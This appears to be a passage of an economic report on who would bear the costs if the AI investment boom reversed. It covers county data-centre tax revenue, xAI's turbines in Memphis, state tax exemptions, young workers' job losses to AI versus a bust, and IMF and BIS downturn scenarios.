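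The taxable value of equipment can fall quickly. Suppose a county values equipment at 50% of its cost in the first year, then 40%, 30%, 20%, and 10% from the fifth year on. Owners replace a fifth of their equipment each year, so there are five batches of different ages. If each batch cost $100 million, their total taxable value is $150 million. If the owners stop buying but keep what they have, that total drops to $110 million after one year and $80 million after two, a fall of 47%.

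A mild version of this has already happened in Loudoun. The county overestimated its revenue one year because owners were slow to upgrade equipment, mainly due to electricity grid problems, according to Data Center Dynamics. A 2022 study for neighbouring Prince William County noted that operators seemed to be keeping equipment longer, which affects the same tax. If AI investment halved, hyperscalers would have a strong reason to keep old chips even longer.

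The estimated loss depends on the assumed three-quarters share. Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025) lists $147.1 million from business equipment and $144.2 million from real estate, close to an even split. With that split, the county in the example would lose 10% of its revenue instead of 15%. On Loudoun's $1.3 billion, the loss would be about $325 million a year with the even split and $490 million with the three-quarters share, or roughly $720 and $1,080 per resident.

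Departing tenants would reduce revenue in the example county less than ageing equipment would. If one tenant in five left and took its equipment, the county would lose 6% of its revenue through lower equipment tax receipts. If the value of the land and buildings also fell by a fifth, it would lose another 2%.

The county can then raise taxes or cut spending, as Loudoun's budget director, Megan Bourke, told Marketplace. If homeowners provided $400 million of the example county's revenue and had to fill the whole $150 million gap, their tax bills would rise by more than a third. If the county cut spending instead, the cuts would affect schoolchildren, staff and other users of its services.

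Loudoun has created a Revenue Stabilization Fund, which it will fill mostly with data-centre taxes. While considering the idea, the county discussed setting aside more than $70 million. That would cover less than two months of a $490 million yearly gap, so it suits forecasting errors better than a lasting fall in revenue. The county has a better defence in its six-year building plan, where it is using more data-centre money in place of new borrowing, because it can postpone road projects when revenue falls but not debt payments. Local taxes now fund $1.25 billion of that plan, up from $903 million in the version two years earlier, according to Loudoun Coalition.

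### Memphis and the gas turbines

Loudoun's gains are spread over a whole county, but the harm from a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is concentrated in one part of the city. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre called Colossus beside Boxtown, a historically Black community in southwest Memphis. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company ran as many as 35 gas turbines there without a permit or controls on smog-forming pollution. xAI applied for permits six months after the turbines started.

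Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that turbines have no such exemption and that more than 364 days had passed anyway (Fortune, 2025). The centre was representing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that had given notice that it intended to sue xAI. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that large turbines don't need permits if they are classed as temporary engines.

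The Shelby County Health Department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. The turbines must have equipment that removes nitrogen oxides, and the department said the company had met all applicable regulations, according to the Tri-State Defender. In a statement carried by the television station WREG, xAI said the new equipment would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". This claim concerns the 15 permitted turbines and does not address the complaint about those that had already run without controls. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) complained that xAI was still using turbines the permit did not cover.

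There is little evidence on health effects. WREG reported that a study commissioned by the city found no elevated levels of pollution, which is some reassurance about the air where and when the researchers tested it. But nitrogen oxides form ozone in sunlight, often some distance downwind, so tests near the site can miss part of the harm. Measuring illness would require comparing, say, asthma cases before and after the turbines started, in Boxtown and in similar areas farther away. A permit review before the turbines started would also have produced an estimate of their emissions. JLARC's mild findings on Virginia's diesel generators are no substitute, because those generators run mostly for maintenance, whereas xAI used turbines to power its computers every day.

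An average across the city would be misleading. If, hypothetically, the turbines caused $10 million of health damage a year, that would be about $17 for each of the roughly 600,000 people in Memphis. But if half of the damage fell on the 10,000 people who live nearest, they would bear $500 each. Any tax that xAI pays benefits the whole city, so the people of Boxtown could lose heavily while the average resident gained.

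Some of the burden also falls on people in a neighbouring state. In March 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator let xAI run dozens of turbines in Southaven, just south of Memphis, to power a second data centre called Colossus 2. The company plans 41 turbines, according to the NAACP (2026), which also objected that the regulator had held the public hearing nearly three hours from the affected communities. Measuring the effects on Tennessee alone would leave out people in Mississippi who live beside the turbines that power a data centre in Memphis.

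### What states give up in sales tax

Most states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption saved companies $1.94 billion in the 2025 budget year, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That is about $220 per resident. Five companies received 82% of the benefit, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group, citing the state's legislative audit commission, JLARC. Since their shareholders live all over the world, much of the gain leaves Virginia.

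Two official estimates of Virginia's return on its data-centre tax exemption differ mainly because one counts only state revenue and the other adds local taxes. JLARC found that each dollar of lost tax generated about 48 cents of other state revenue, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Department of Taxation, which includes local taxes, reports $1.70 of revenue per dollar over five years. For investments made in 2024 and 2025, it estimates $3.23 billion of lost tax, $1.72 billion of new state revenue and $3.63 billion of new local revenue. The state therefore recovers only 53 cents of each dollar, close to JLARC's figure, while counties such as Loudoun collect $1.12. The exemption moves money from taxpayers across Virginia to the places that host data centres.

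The department's result also depends on its assumption, taken from an earlier JLARC estimate, that 10% of the data centre investment would have come without the exemption. On that assumption, the exemption leaves state and local governments together about $1.25 billion better off. They would break even if the share were about a quarter, because Virginia could have taxed that investment in full. The companies have a reason to exaggerate how much the exemption matters to them.

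JLARC's economic model omits health and environmental costs from the industry's energy use, and its total of $2.7 billion in lost tax over ten years is probably too low because the state changed its record-keeping, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). The department's estimate relies on figures companies reported about themselves and leaves out any local tax breaks. It also counts existing jobs as saved by the exemption, which makes the return look better.

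*Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) found that states were uneven in disclosing the revenue they lose to data centre tax breaks, even though an accounting rule requires disclosure. A year later its publisher, Good Jobs First, which campaigns against these tax breaks, found that 14 states did not disclose their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). A national total built from published figures is therefore too low. But the group's figures are gross losses, which do not subtract the tax that data centres pay or allow for projects that would have gone elsewhere without the tax breaks.

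The National Taxpayers Union argues that these exemptions cost nothing, because states normally exempt business equipment on the grounds that sales tax is meant for final consumers. Data centres get no special favour if a state would otherwise exempt all business equipment, but they do get a subsidy if it taxes an accountant's computers and exempts a hyperscaler's.

States have mostly worried about how much their data center tax exemptions cost. Ohio repealed its exemption in June 2026 after Governor Mike DeWine revealed that it had cost $1.6 billion instead of the projected $136 million, and Illinois and Arizona then paused theirs, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*.

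If a reversal halved investment, Virginia's yearly loss would drop to about $970 million, but the state would not have an extra $970 million to spend. It would collect no tax on equipment that companies didn't buy, and it would lose income tax from the people who had been building data centres.

### When share prices fall, so does income tax

States that tax income from shares also risk losing revenue when share prices fall. California, home to Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, taxes profits on shares as ordinary income and gets much of its income tax from a small number of rich people. After the dot-com bubble burst, its income-tax revenue fell by about a quarter in the 2001–02 budget year.

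State revenue from taxing share sales can fall faster than share prices because the tax applies only to the profit. Suppose an investor bought a share for $50 and could sell it for $100. At a state tax rate of 10%, the sale would bring in $5. If the price falls 40%, to $60, the profit is only $10 and the tax is $1, a drop of 80%. Some investors will put off selling, and others will deduct their losses from other profits, so the state may collect even less. The tax on shares that employees receive as pay falls by only 40%, in line with the price.

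A state that got 15% of its income tax from profits on shares and 10% from employees' shares would then lose 16% of its income tax. Any forecast of California's budget therefore depends partly on a forecast of technology share prices. Many people pay tax on a sale the following spring, so a state's budget can look healthy for months after the market has fallen.

The $7.8 trillion loss on households' shares is before tax, so it already includes the tax that governments lose on those shares. The investor in the example loses $40 before tax but owes the state $4 less, so the investor bears $36 of the loss and the state bears $4. California may still be better off than it would have been without the boom, because it keeps the tax on profits that people realised between 2023 and 2026.

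### The November votes and who a pause affects

On 3 November 2026, two days before the first broad plunge in technology shares, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 restrictive or critical measures that passed, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed review of certain developments.

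Voters' complaints included energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to these complaints, which Black environmental organisers had fought for years.

The result is weaker evidence of national opinion than 40 out of 41 suggests. Ohio held 21 of the votes, nine of the 41 were non-binding, and such measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already angered people. But polls point the same way. The share of Virginia voters comfortable with a data centre in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to The Commonwealth Institute.

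A construction pause helps people who would have lived beside the new buildings, and it can hold down electricity prices across a region. It also helps the owners of existing data centres, who face fewer competitors and can charge their customers higher rents. Construction workers lose work, and landowners lose the chance to sell farmland at data-centre prices. If the developer moves to the next county, the noise and the tax revenue move too, and the country gains little.

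For a county's budget, a pause is much milder than a bust. Loudoun's existing data centres would keep replacing their equipment during a pause, so the county's revenue would level off, whereas in a bust they might stop replacing it. Even in a pause, Loudoun would have to adjust if it had planned its spending around growth, because data centres provide more than two-thirds of its new tax revenue.

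A pause can even save developers money if it comes just before a bust. The $1 billion data centre described earlier lost its owners $210 million when rents fell and made them $490 million when rents didn't fall. Voters who blocked it would have prevented the loss in the first case and the gain in the second.

Voters in Perry, Ohio, chose to protect the community without stopping construction by requiring financial guarantees from hyperscale developers that want certain tax incentives. If the example county had required its data centres to guarantee their current tax payments, the owners would bear the $150 million yearly loss from ageing equipment for as long as the guarantee lasted.

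## Separating workers' losses to AI from losses to a bust

An AI boom can lead to lost jobs or pay in two opposite ways. Displacement happens when an employer needs fewer people, or pays them less, because AI does part of their work. It grows as AI gets better and cheaper. A bust loss happens when investors stop paying for AI and an employer that depends on that spending cuts jobs.

Workers' losses to AI should be counted separately from their losses to a bust. Suppose an insurer uses AI to replace ten claims clerks in 2026, and a builder lays off ten electricians in 2027 because a hyperscaler has cancelled a data centre. The clerks' losses should be attributed to the boom, because they would have happened even if it had lasted. The reversal caused only the electricians' losses, so a report that attributed all 20 job losses to it would double the correct number.

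### Four groups of workers

One way to separate the losses is to sort jobs by how much of the work AI can do and by how much the employer depends on AI spending. The table gives an example of each combination, with an invented change in the number of jobs over the first year of a reversal.

| | Employer depends little on AI spending | Employer depends heavily on AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do few of the tasks** | Care-home aides: −2% | Electricians on data-centre sites: −22% |
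| **AI can do many of the tasks** | Insurance clerks: −6% | Junior programmers at a neocloud: −32% |

Neither AI nor the bust affects the aides directly, so their 2% fall measures the general weakness of the economy. The clerks lost 4 points more than the aides, an estimate of displacement by AI, and the electricians lost 20 points more, an estimate of losses from the bust. If the effects simply added up, the programmers would have lost 2 + 4 + 20 = 26%.

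They lost 32%, so the other 6 points come from AI and the bust acting together. For example, a neocloud that is short of cash has a stronger reason to let AI write its code. Arithmetic can't divide those 6 points between AI and the bust, so a sound estimate would report them as a separate figure.

The comparison is misleading if people move between the groups. Suppose there are 100 young clerks and 100 young aides, and ten clerks become aides, leaving 90 clerks and 110 aides. Clerks' jobs are now 18% below where they would be if they had grown as fast as aides' jobs, yet nobody is out of work. The ten may earn less than before, but that loss is much smaller than if they had lost their jobs and found no others.

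The aides are also a poor comparison group for the electricians, because high interest rates hurt construction more than care homes. Electricians who wire houses would be a better one, since they face the same interest rates but do not depend on AI spending. American industry codes make this comparison hard, because a contractor can have the same code whether it builds offices or data centres.

Some losses fit neither definition. If a hyperscaler cuts staff to help pay for chips, AI has not taken over their work, and investment has risen rather than fallen. A bust might bring those jobs back. A graduate who has never had a job has no employer to classify, so the comparison has to count jobs rather than the people who lost them.

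### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on displacement comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, using ratings based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Newer models can do more, so some jobs rated safe may no longer be safe.

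Total employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose about 4%. That rules out mass displacement at these firms so far.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in those two groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89 jobs instead of 110). In July 2025 this shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

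AI investment was rising throughout these years, so a bust cannot have caused the shortfall. The shortfall is also not just a reversal of the technology industry's hiring spree during the pandemic, because the result is only slightly smaller without technology firms and unchanged without computer occupations. The non-technology firms are the closest match in the data to the insurer in the table.

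The gap widened by 4 points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach about 25% by the end of 2027 even without a bust, so only a larger gap would be evidence of losses from a bust.

Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people. Workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and among young workers the decline was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. Counting layoffs would miss this kind of displacement because it produces no layoff notices.

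The losses were also concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured with Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more of such use. Where people used AI to help with their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers.

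### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that their estimate is the causal effect of AI. It changes most when they account for education. In a longer-running sample, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference was about 9 points.

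The better figure depends on why education matters. If graduates' jobs are declining because AI is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is closer to the truth. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, 9 is closer.

The gap between exposed and other occupations also began to move before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on others between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took them below their 2018–19 position relative to others. Most of that further fall came after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so the pandemic is a weak explanation for it.

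The harder problem is that the gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In that survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell only 2.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. The ADP figure for a comparable period is 13.2 points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of their revised results, attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

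The ADP sample favours large firms that have survived since 2021, so it cannot show whether new companies are hiring the people these firms turned away. Comparing workers within the same firm is the best available way to separate displacement by AI from an employer's own troubles, because it removes any shock that hits the whole firm. These comparisons still point to a decline in employment among young workers, but the estimates are less precise and depend more on the method.

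Other economists suspect that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, since many of those jobs can be done from home and remote work makes it harder to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI and junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires.

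### Fewer jobs without more unemployment

Studies of unemployment seem to conflict. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster. The slower job finding matches the payroll evidence on hiring.

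Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They expected 2026 to be the first year when AI was used widely enough at work to show an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

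Both results can be right. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a restaurant is employed, so unemployment does not rise, but there is one fewer programmer employed. In the ADP data, the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for 57% of young workers' jobs in November 2022. The 11% fall in those groups would by itself have cut young workers' total employment by about 6%, but growth in other occupations offset most of the loss, so the total fell only 1.9%.

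So the 19% shortfall reflects a shift between kinds of work at least as much as a loss of work. A fair estimate of the cost to these workers would be the difference between what they earn and what they would have earned in the jobs they did not get, but nobody has measured that yet. The ADP pay data do not help much, because they cover people who did get the exposed jobs and show little difference in base pay.

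In summer 2026, a YouGov survey commissioned by sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3%, or fewer than 40 people, said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Respondents may be wrong about why they lost a job, and the survey could not count jobs that employers never advertised.

### What the Federal Reserve's governors concluded

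Two Federal Reserve governors gave similar assessments in the autumn. Lisa Cook said on 28 September that there was limited evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market (Irwin 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). A day later Michael Barr said AI had not yet had a material effect on jobs, but that governments and businesses should prepare now (Campbell 2026, *Barr*). In a speech at Yale on 12 November, Barr spoke of "relatively little displacement" and some evidence of AI adding jobs, Reuters reported. But he also saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers".

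These statements do not contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the ADP sample, and 57% of those jobs were in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs is at most slightly more than 1% of all jobs in the sample. A governor who monitors total employment could reasonably call that immaterial, even though it matters to a 23-year-old looking for work as a programmer.

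Changes in output can help separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to a bust. When a bust reduces spending, the Fed can lower interest rates to encourage it. In February, Cook warned that the same policy might not relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, because output can keep growing strongly while AI puts people out of work, according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). If output and jobs fall together, a bust is the more likely cause. This test works better over several years than over a few months, because a company that lays off staff in a slump can also produce more per worker for a while.

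Fed staff have sketched possible outcomes for jobs, productivity and growth, but the chairman, Kevin Warsh, stressed that these were illustrations, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs*. The Fed has no forecast that would separate workers' losses to AI from losses to a bust.

### Who gained work from the boom

Construction workers probably gained the most jobs. Irwin reports that Cook is concerned about data-centre investment drawing labour from the rest of the economy and raising costs there. That would add to inflation, but it would also let electricians ask for higher pay.

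Virginia has the clearest job figures. Data centres support 74,000 jobs there, 59,000 of them in construction. If investment halved, as in the common scenario, and construction jobs fell in proportion, about 29,500 of them would go. If one tenant in five left and a fifth of the other 15,000 jobs went too, another 3,000 would be lost. The combined loss would be 44% of the total. Construction would account for nine-tenths of that loss, and those jobs would go even if the existing data centres stayed full.

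A worker who loses a job in the bust can still be better off than without the boom. The electrician in the earlier example earns $30,000 a year more on data centres than elsewhere, so three years of the boom bring an extra $90,000. If the work then stops and it takes six months to find a $90,000 job, the electrician loses $45,000 and is still $45,000 ahead. Ignoring unemployment benefits, the gain disappears only after a full year without work. It would disappear sooner if other electricians were looking at the same time and pushed pay down. For example, two years at $75,000 after the six months off would cut the gain to $15,000.

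People who moved for the work, or borrowed expecting the pay to last, could do worse. So could apprentices who trained for a specialised job, such as installing cooling systems, and had too little time to earn much from it.

Pay for AI engineers and chip designers grew more than their numbers did, and much of that pay can come as shares. Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 in salary and receives $150,000 of shares a year. If the share price falls 40% and the employer does not issue more shares to make up for it, the engineer's yearly pay falls by $60,000, or 20%, even if nobody is laid off. The ADP data count only base pay, so this loss would not appear in them. People could also easily mistake it for displacement by AI, because programming is one of the occupations where AI does the most work.

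Some gains went to people outside the industry. In Dixon's survey, about 6% of workers said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data or checking that AI systems comply with the law, and about 9% reported a promotion related to AI. Fewer workers, 3%, reported losing a job, but a promotion is usually worth less than a job. Whether a bust would hurt these workers depends on who employs them. A bank's AI compliance officer is safe as long as the bank uses AI, but a data labeller may depend on one developer's budget.

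### Careers after the 1990s technology boom

Workers who join a booming industry can lose income long after the bust. Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray studied skilled French workers who entered the information and communications technology sector during the late-1990s boom. In the long run, these workers earned less than similar workers who had started in other sectors.

The result is surprising because these workers had joined an industry whose products later spread widely. Demand for the technology recovered, as it did for American fibre networks, but the early workers did not share fully in the recovery. One plausible reason is that skills in a fast-changing field go out of date. Someone who learned to build websites in 1999 was competing a few years later with graduates who had learned newer tools. Another is the timing of their first years at work. Fortune (2026) reported that Barr has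 pointed to research showing that entering a weak labour market does lasting damage to earnings.

If the workers' skills went out of date, they would have lost ground even in a lasting boom, so the loss should be attributed to the boom. If the crash interrupted their careers, the loss should be attributed to the reversal.

Suppose an engineer with such a career earns $10,000 a year more than a friend in another industry for four years, then $4,000 a year less for the next fifteen. The engineer earns $20,000 less in total. Discounted at 3% a year, the loss is about $5,000. At 7%, the engineer gains about $6,000, because the higher pay comes first. An engineer who saved the early money might not regret the choice.

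The French result applies best to today's young AI engineers, whose tools are changing even faster. It applies less well to electricians, since wiring a data centre is a lot like wiring a hospital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found employment growing faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge learned by practice, and a tradesperson's knowledge is largely of that kind. France has stricter rules on dismissal than the United States, so the size of the loss could be quite different there.

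### Would a bust bring displaced jobs back?

The best historical evidence suggests that a bust would add to any job losses AI caused during the boom, not reverse them. Economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs, which follow set procedures, such as clerical and assembly-line work, disappear mainly in recessions, even though the technology that could replace these workers was spreading all the time.

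Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks and AI can do the work of 30 of them. In good times, the managers avoid layoffs by not replacing the five clerks who leave each year, so the staff falls to 70 in six years. If a recession comes at the start, they lay off 30 at once and do not rehire when business recovers.

The insurer ends up with 70 clerks either way, so AI accounts for the permanent loss of 30 jobs. The recession made those jobs disappear sooner. At the end of the first year, the insurer has 25 fewer clerks than it would have had without the recession, and the gap then shrinks to 20, 15, 10, 5 and finally zero in the years that follow. The recession's effect is temporary, but it adds up to 75 years of lost work.

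A recession also changes who bears the displacement. In good times the insurer hires fewer young people, which is the pattern in the payroll data, but in a recession it lays off clerks who already have the job and may have a mortgage.

A bust might protect workers from AI. If investors stopped covering developers' losses and prices rose, some employers would find that AI was no longer worth using. Developers would also have less money for chips and research, so AI would take longer to learn the tasks it cannot do yet.

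Higher AI prices would probably save few of the jobs AI can already do. Suppose an insurer pays $5,000 a year for AI that does the work of a clerk who would cost $50,000. OpenAI's costs were about 2.09 times its revenue in the third quarter. If the price of AI rose by that multiple to cover them, the insurer would pay about $10,450, still far less than a clerk would cost. The price would have to rise tenfold before the insurer had a reason to rehire. If developers and hyperscalers had built too much capacity, the price of computing could fall instead.

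Slower progress is the stronger half of the argument. Slower progress would not restore the 30 clerks' jobs, but it might protect some of the other 70 for a few years. A bust could therefore hurt clerks whose work AI can already do and help those whose work it is close to being able to do. Governments would need to distinguish between these groups when helping displaced workers.

The AI evidence does not fit Jaimovich and Siu's pattern neatly, because the shortfall among young workers has widened without a recession. But hiring has been weak. In a February 2026 speech, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, Barr said that American job creation had been near zero over the previous year. Employers may have been able to cut junior work without layoffs because so few were hiring anyway. If so, the recession pattern could still appear among older workers,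 who have so far been spared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month, so researchers could use them to test the two arguments if AI investment fell. If the shortfall among young workers outside technology firms began to shrink, the bust would be slowing AI's spread. If it grew much faster than 4 points a year and a shortfall also appeared among workers in their forties, employers would be using the slump to replace people they had been reluctant to dismiss.

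## Estimating the wider downturn, at home and abroad

A waiter who owns no shares, never uses AI and lives far from any data centre can still lose his job when the boom reverses. Households whose shares have fallen eat out less, and so do builders who have lost data centre work. The fund that lends to his restaurant may also charge more interest or demand repayment. Economists can estimate the effect of lost share wealth fairly well and the effect of lost investment roughly, but they have little basis for estimating the effect of tighter credit.

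### Less spending by shareholders

The wealth effect, the change in household spending that follows a change in household wealth, is hard to measure because good economic news raises share prices and spending at the same time. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) deals with this by comparing different parts of the United States. When the national market rises, places whose residents own many shares gain more wealth than places whose residents own few. Jobs and pay also grew more in the places with many shares, but only in industries that sell to local people, such as restaurants, and not in those that sell to the whole country. That points to shareholders' own spending as the cause, because industries that sell nationwide depend little on local customers.

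From these results they estimate that people cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $10 trillion loss would cut spending by about $320 billion a year, or 1% of the roughly $32 trillion US output. In the common scenario, American households lose $7.8 trillion on shares outside pensions and up to $8.9 trillion with pensions included, so their spending falls by $250 billion to $285 billion a year.

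That sum is a loss to the people who would have earned it, such as the waiter and the restaurant's owner. It is not a further loss to shareholders, who have already lost the wealth and now save more of their income.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also estimate that a 20% rise in share prices increases total pay by at least 1.7% and hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years, unless the central bank counteracts it. If a fall works the same way in reverse, the common scenario's 12% drop in the whole market would cut total pay by at least 1% and hours by at least 0.4%. With about 160 million employees in the country, the fall in hours would be equivalent to more than 600,000 jobs.

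The effect could be larger now. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), the ratio of share wealth to income has more than doubled since 2010, so a 12% fall removes more wealth relative to income than it used to. But households gained $10.7 trillion on shares in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and many had probably not raised their spending yet. Households that never started spending their gains have less to cut when those gains disappear.

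### Less building by companies

If yearly AI investment halves from $1 trillion, companies spend $500 billion less. American output falls by less, because it includes only what the country produces and much of the equipment comes from abroad. The $1 billion data centre described earlier spent 60% of its budget on chips, servers and networking. By that split, $300 billion of the cut is equipment and $200 billion is mostly construction and power. If half the equipment money would have gone to foreign suppliers, American output falls by $350 billion, or 1.1%. If all of it would have, output falls by $200 billion, or 0.6%.

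The import share is hard to estimate because Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Asia. If a hyperscaler pays $100 for a chip that Nvidia bought from its manufacturers for $30, the other $70 is American output. But most of that $70 is profit, and the shareholders' row already includes that lost profit. The $200 billion matters more to workers because much of it is wages.

The starting figure is even less certain than the import share, because hyperscalers also build outside the United States and researchers disagree about what to include. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) puts American spending on data centres, their equipment and technology factories at 0.8% of output, or about $250 billion a year. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects more than $10 trillion of spending on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven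 years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of output a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Halving this spending would cut output by 0.4% on the first estimate and 1.8% on the second, before subtracting imports.

Together, the wealth and investment effects in the common scenario cut American output by $450 billion to $635 billion, or 1.4% to 2.0%. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the economy to grow 2.3% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). If the whole cut came in one year, growth would drop to between 0.3% and 0.9%. If it were spread over two years, the economy would still grow more than 1% a year.

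This leaves out knock-on effects. The electrician without work eats out less, and then the waiter spends less too. Growth would fall to zero if these effects added 15% to the original cut in the worse case, or about 64% in the milder case. If investment falls from $1 trillion to $500 billion and stays there, it reduces growth only in the year of the fall, but output remains lower for as long as investment does.

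### Less lending to everyone else

Suppose the waiter's restaurant belongs to a small chain that owes $2 million at 9% interest, or $180,000 a year. Nothing about the restaurant has changed when the loan comes due, but the lender has lost money on data centres and asks for 12% to renew it. The chain now pays $240,000 a year, and the extra $60,000 is nearly the pay of two waiters.

An AI downturn can spread to smaller companies because many of them now borrow from the same private-credit funds that lend to technology firms. Funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Some funds for individual investors have already sold assets to return money, although their contracts did not require it. The companies that depend on such funds are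 small, but they create a large share of new jobs.

Circular financing could also spread the trouble among technology companies. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that 14 such deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If a customer gets into difficulty, its supplier loses expected sales and part of the value of its investment at once, and lenders to both companies have reason to worry.

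When share prices fall, companies usually have to pay more to borrow, especially the weaker ones, but severe trouble in the stock and credit markets at once is rare. BIS gives the 2008 crisis and March 2020 as examples. A typical fall in share prices would therefore make loans somewhat more expensive, while a credit freeze like 2008's could do more damage than the wealth and investment effects combined. The losses on AI debt estimated earlier are small compared with the losses on shares, which makes a freeze less likely, since lenders would have to pull back from borrowers who have nothing to do with AI.

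### What the official scenarios assume

Official institutions have modelled an AI reversal several times, but their results measure different things.

| Scenario | Shock assumed | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI share prices, tighter lending | Global growth 0.4% lower | A sharper fall in technology investment, weaker productivity |
| S&P Global, December 2025 | Sharp sell-off, then defaults by indebted technology firms | Over 2.5 million American jobs lost, no recession | Any halt to the rise in AI debt since then |
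| BIS, June 2026 | Productivity gains from AI fall by half, some funding withdrawn | The AI sector's revenue may not cover its investment and debt payments | Any figure for the whole economy |
| IMF, October 2026 | Companies unwind AI investment | Global output up to 0.4% lower by 2028 | The likelihood of the scenario |
| Common scenario | AI-related shares fall 40% (12% for the whole market), AI investment halves | American output 1.4% to 2.0% lower | Credit, knock-on effects, interest-rate cuts |

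The two forecasts from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because companies have since borrowed and spent far more. The IMF described its forecast in *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) and warned that losses would grow if investment fell more sharply, especially in the United States and Asia.

News reports disagree about the IMF's latest result. 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*, reports that by 2028 global output would be up to 0.4% lower, investment up to 1.3% lower and consumption up to 0.6% lower. 凤凰网 reports that global growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. If growth would otherwise be about 3.4%, as the IMF expects for 2027, the second figure would leave it near 2%, while the first would take a few tenths of a point off two years' growth. The 1.3 most likely refers to investment, since the October edition of the IMF's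 *World Economic Outlook* (2026) presents its scenarios as changes in the level of output.

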